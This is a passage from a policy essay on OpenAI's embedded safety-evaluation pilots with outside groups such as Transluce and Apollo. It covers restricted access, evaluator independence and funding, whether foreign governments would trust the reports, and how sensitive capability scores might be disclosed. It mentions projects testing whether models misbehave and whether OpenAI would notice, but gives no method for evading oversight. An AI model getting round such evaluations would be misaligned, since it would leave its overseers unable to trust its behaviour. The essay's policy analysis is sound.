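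The access OpenAI gives Transluce and Apollo falls short of what Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, and that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it was unfavourable.

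Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Zvi, had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already publicly promised much more access.

Apollo's relations with OpenAI had worsened by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo found the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article included no reply from OpenAI to that complaint. Apollo probably had reservations from the beginning, given the word "towards" in the title of its November announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

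### Whether a foreign government would accept their reports

A foreign government would first notice that OpenAI chose all four evaluators. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has a legitimate reason to keep spies out of its offices. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to write a harsh report, even if OpenAI never asks it to soften one.

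Payment raises the same concern, and the four organisations differ in their financial ties to OpenAI. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Earlier in the year, OpenAI listed METR, but not Apollo, among the testers with no financial ties to it. Goodfire is harder to regard as independent. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, and Zvi thinks Goodfire's new role looks a lot like contract work.

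Some of the terms would reassure a government. Transluce will disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain the limits on its work. Foreign readers could then see which conclusions to discount. They could not fully do this with METR and Redwood's summary of their summer review. Transluce will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any government.

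People have long had similar doubts about company auditors, because the companies they examine pay them. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on its exchanges. China kept the board's inspectors out of audit firms in China and Hong Kong until 2022, when it let them in after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. The United States was willing to rely on foreign auditors paid by foreign companies only if it could check their work, and no comparable board inspects AI evaluators.

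Even an evaluator that everyone trusted might test for the wrong things. All four November projects concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, so none would replace the institute's 200 questions. Zvi adds that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

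The reports may also come too late. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so a foreign government would learn nothing from Transluce about an unreleased model. Apollo's reports could still influence how OpenAI trains later models, but a four-month project is too slow for a decision about a launch three weeks away.

A government could ask for better terms, such as nominating one of the evaluators, helping to pay for the work through a fund that no developer controls, and receiving the full report in confidence. It could also supply questions for the evaluator to use. An American firm with trusted staff might then be able to run a test that the developer wouldn't allow a foreign agency to run. Unlike Hungary's proposed team of European experts, the evaluator would need no legal power over the developer.

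On the terms announced so far, a foreign government would have good reason to treat these reports as extra evidence about a model's behaviour, but much less reason to give up its own testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Sensitive results and home-government vetoes

A model's test score can do harm even if the questions and the weights stay hidden. If a model answered 190 of 200 biology questions correctly, publishing the result would show criminals and spies which model to misuse or steal. Keeping it secret would leave other governments and the public unaware of the danger. The developer might also fear the effect on its investors or customers, and its home government might classify the result.

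The developer and the institute can settle some of this before the test. They might agree to publish only whether the score was above a threshold, and to give the developer a month to strengthen its safeguards. But if the institute announces that one model is below the threshold and then says nothing about a second, readers will guess that the second scored above it.

Technical protection also does little to reduce the penalty a developer can expect from its home government. A sealed machine makes a leak less likely and might give the developer a better legal argument. Under a directive like the one on Fable 5, for example, the developer's lawyers could say that a foreign institute that receives only a score has never had access to the model. But when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, it made no legal claim that a lawyer could contest. It wanted American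 systems secured first, and encrypting AISI's questions would not have changed that.
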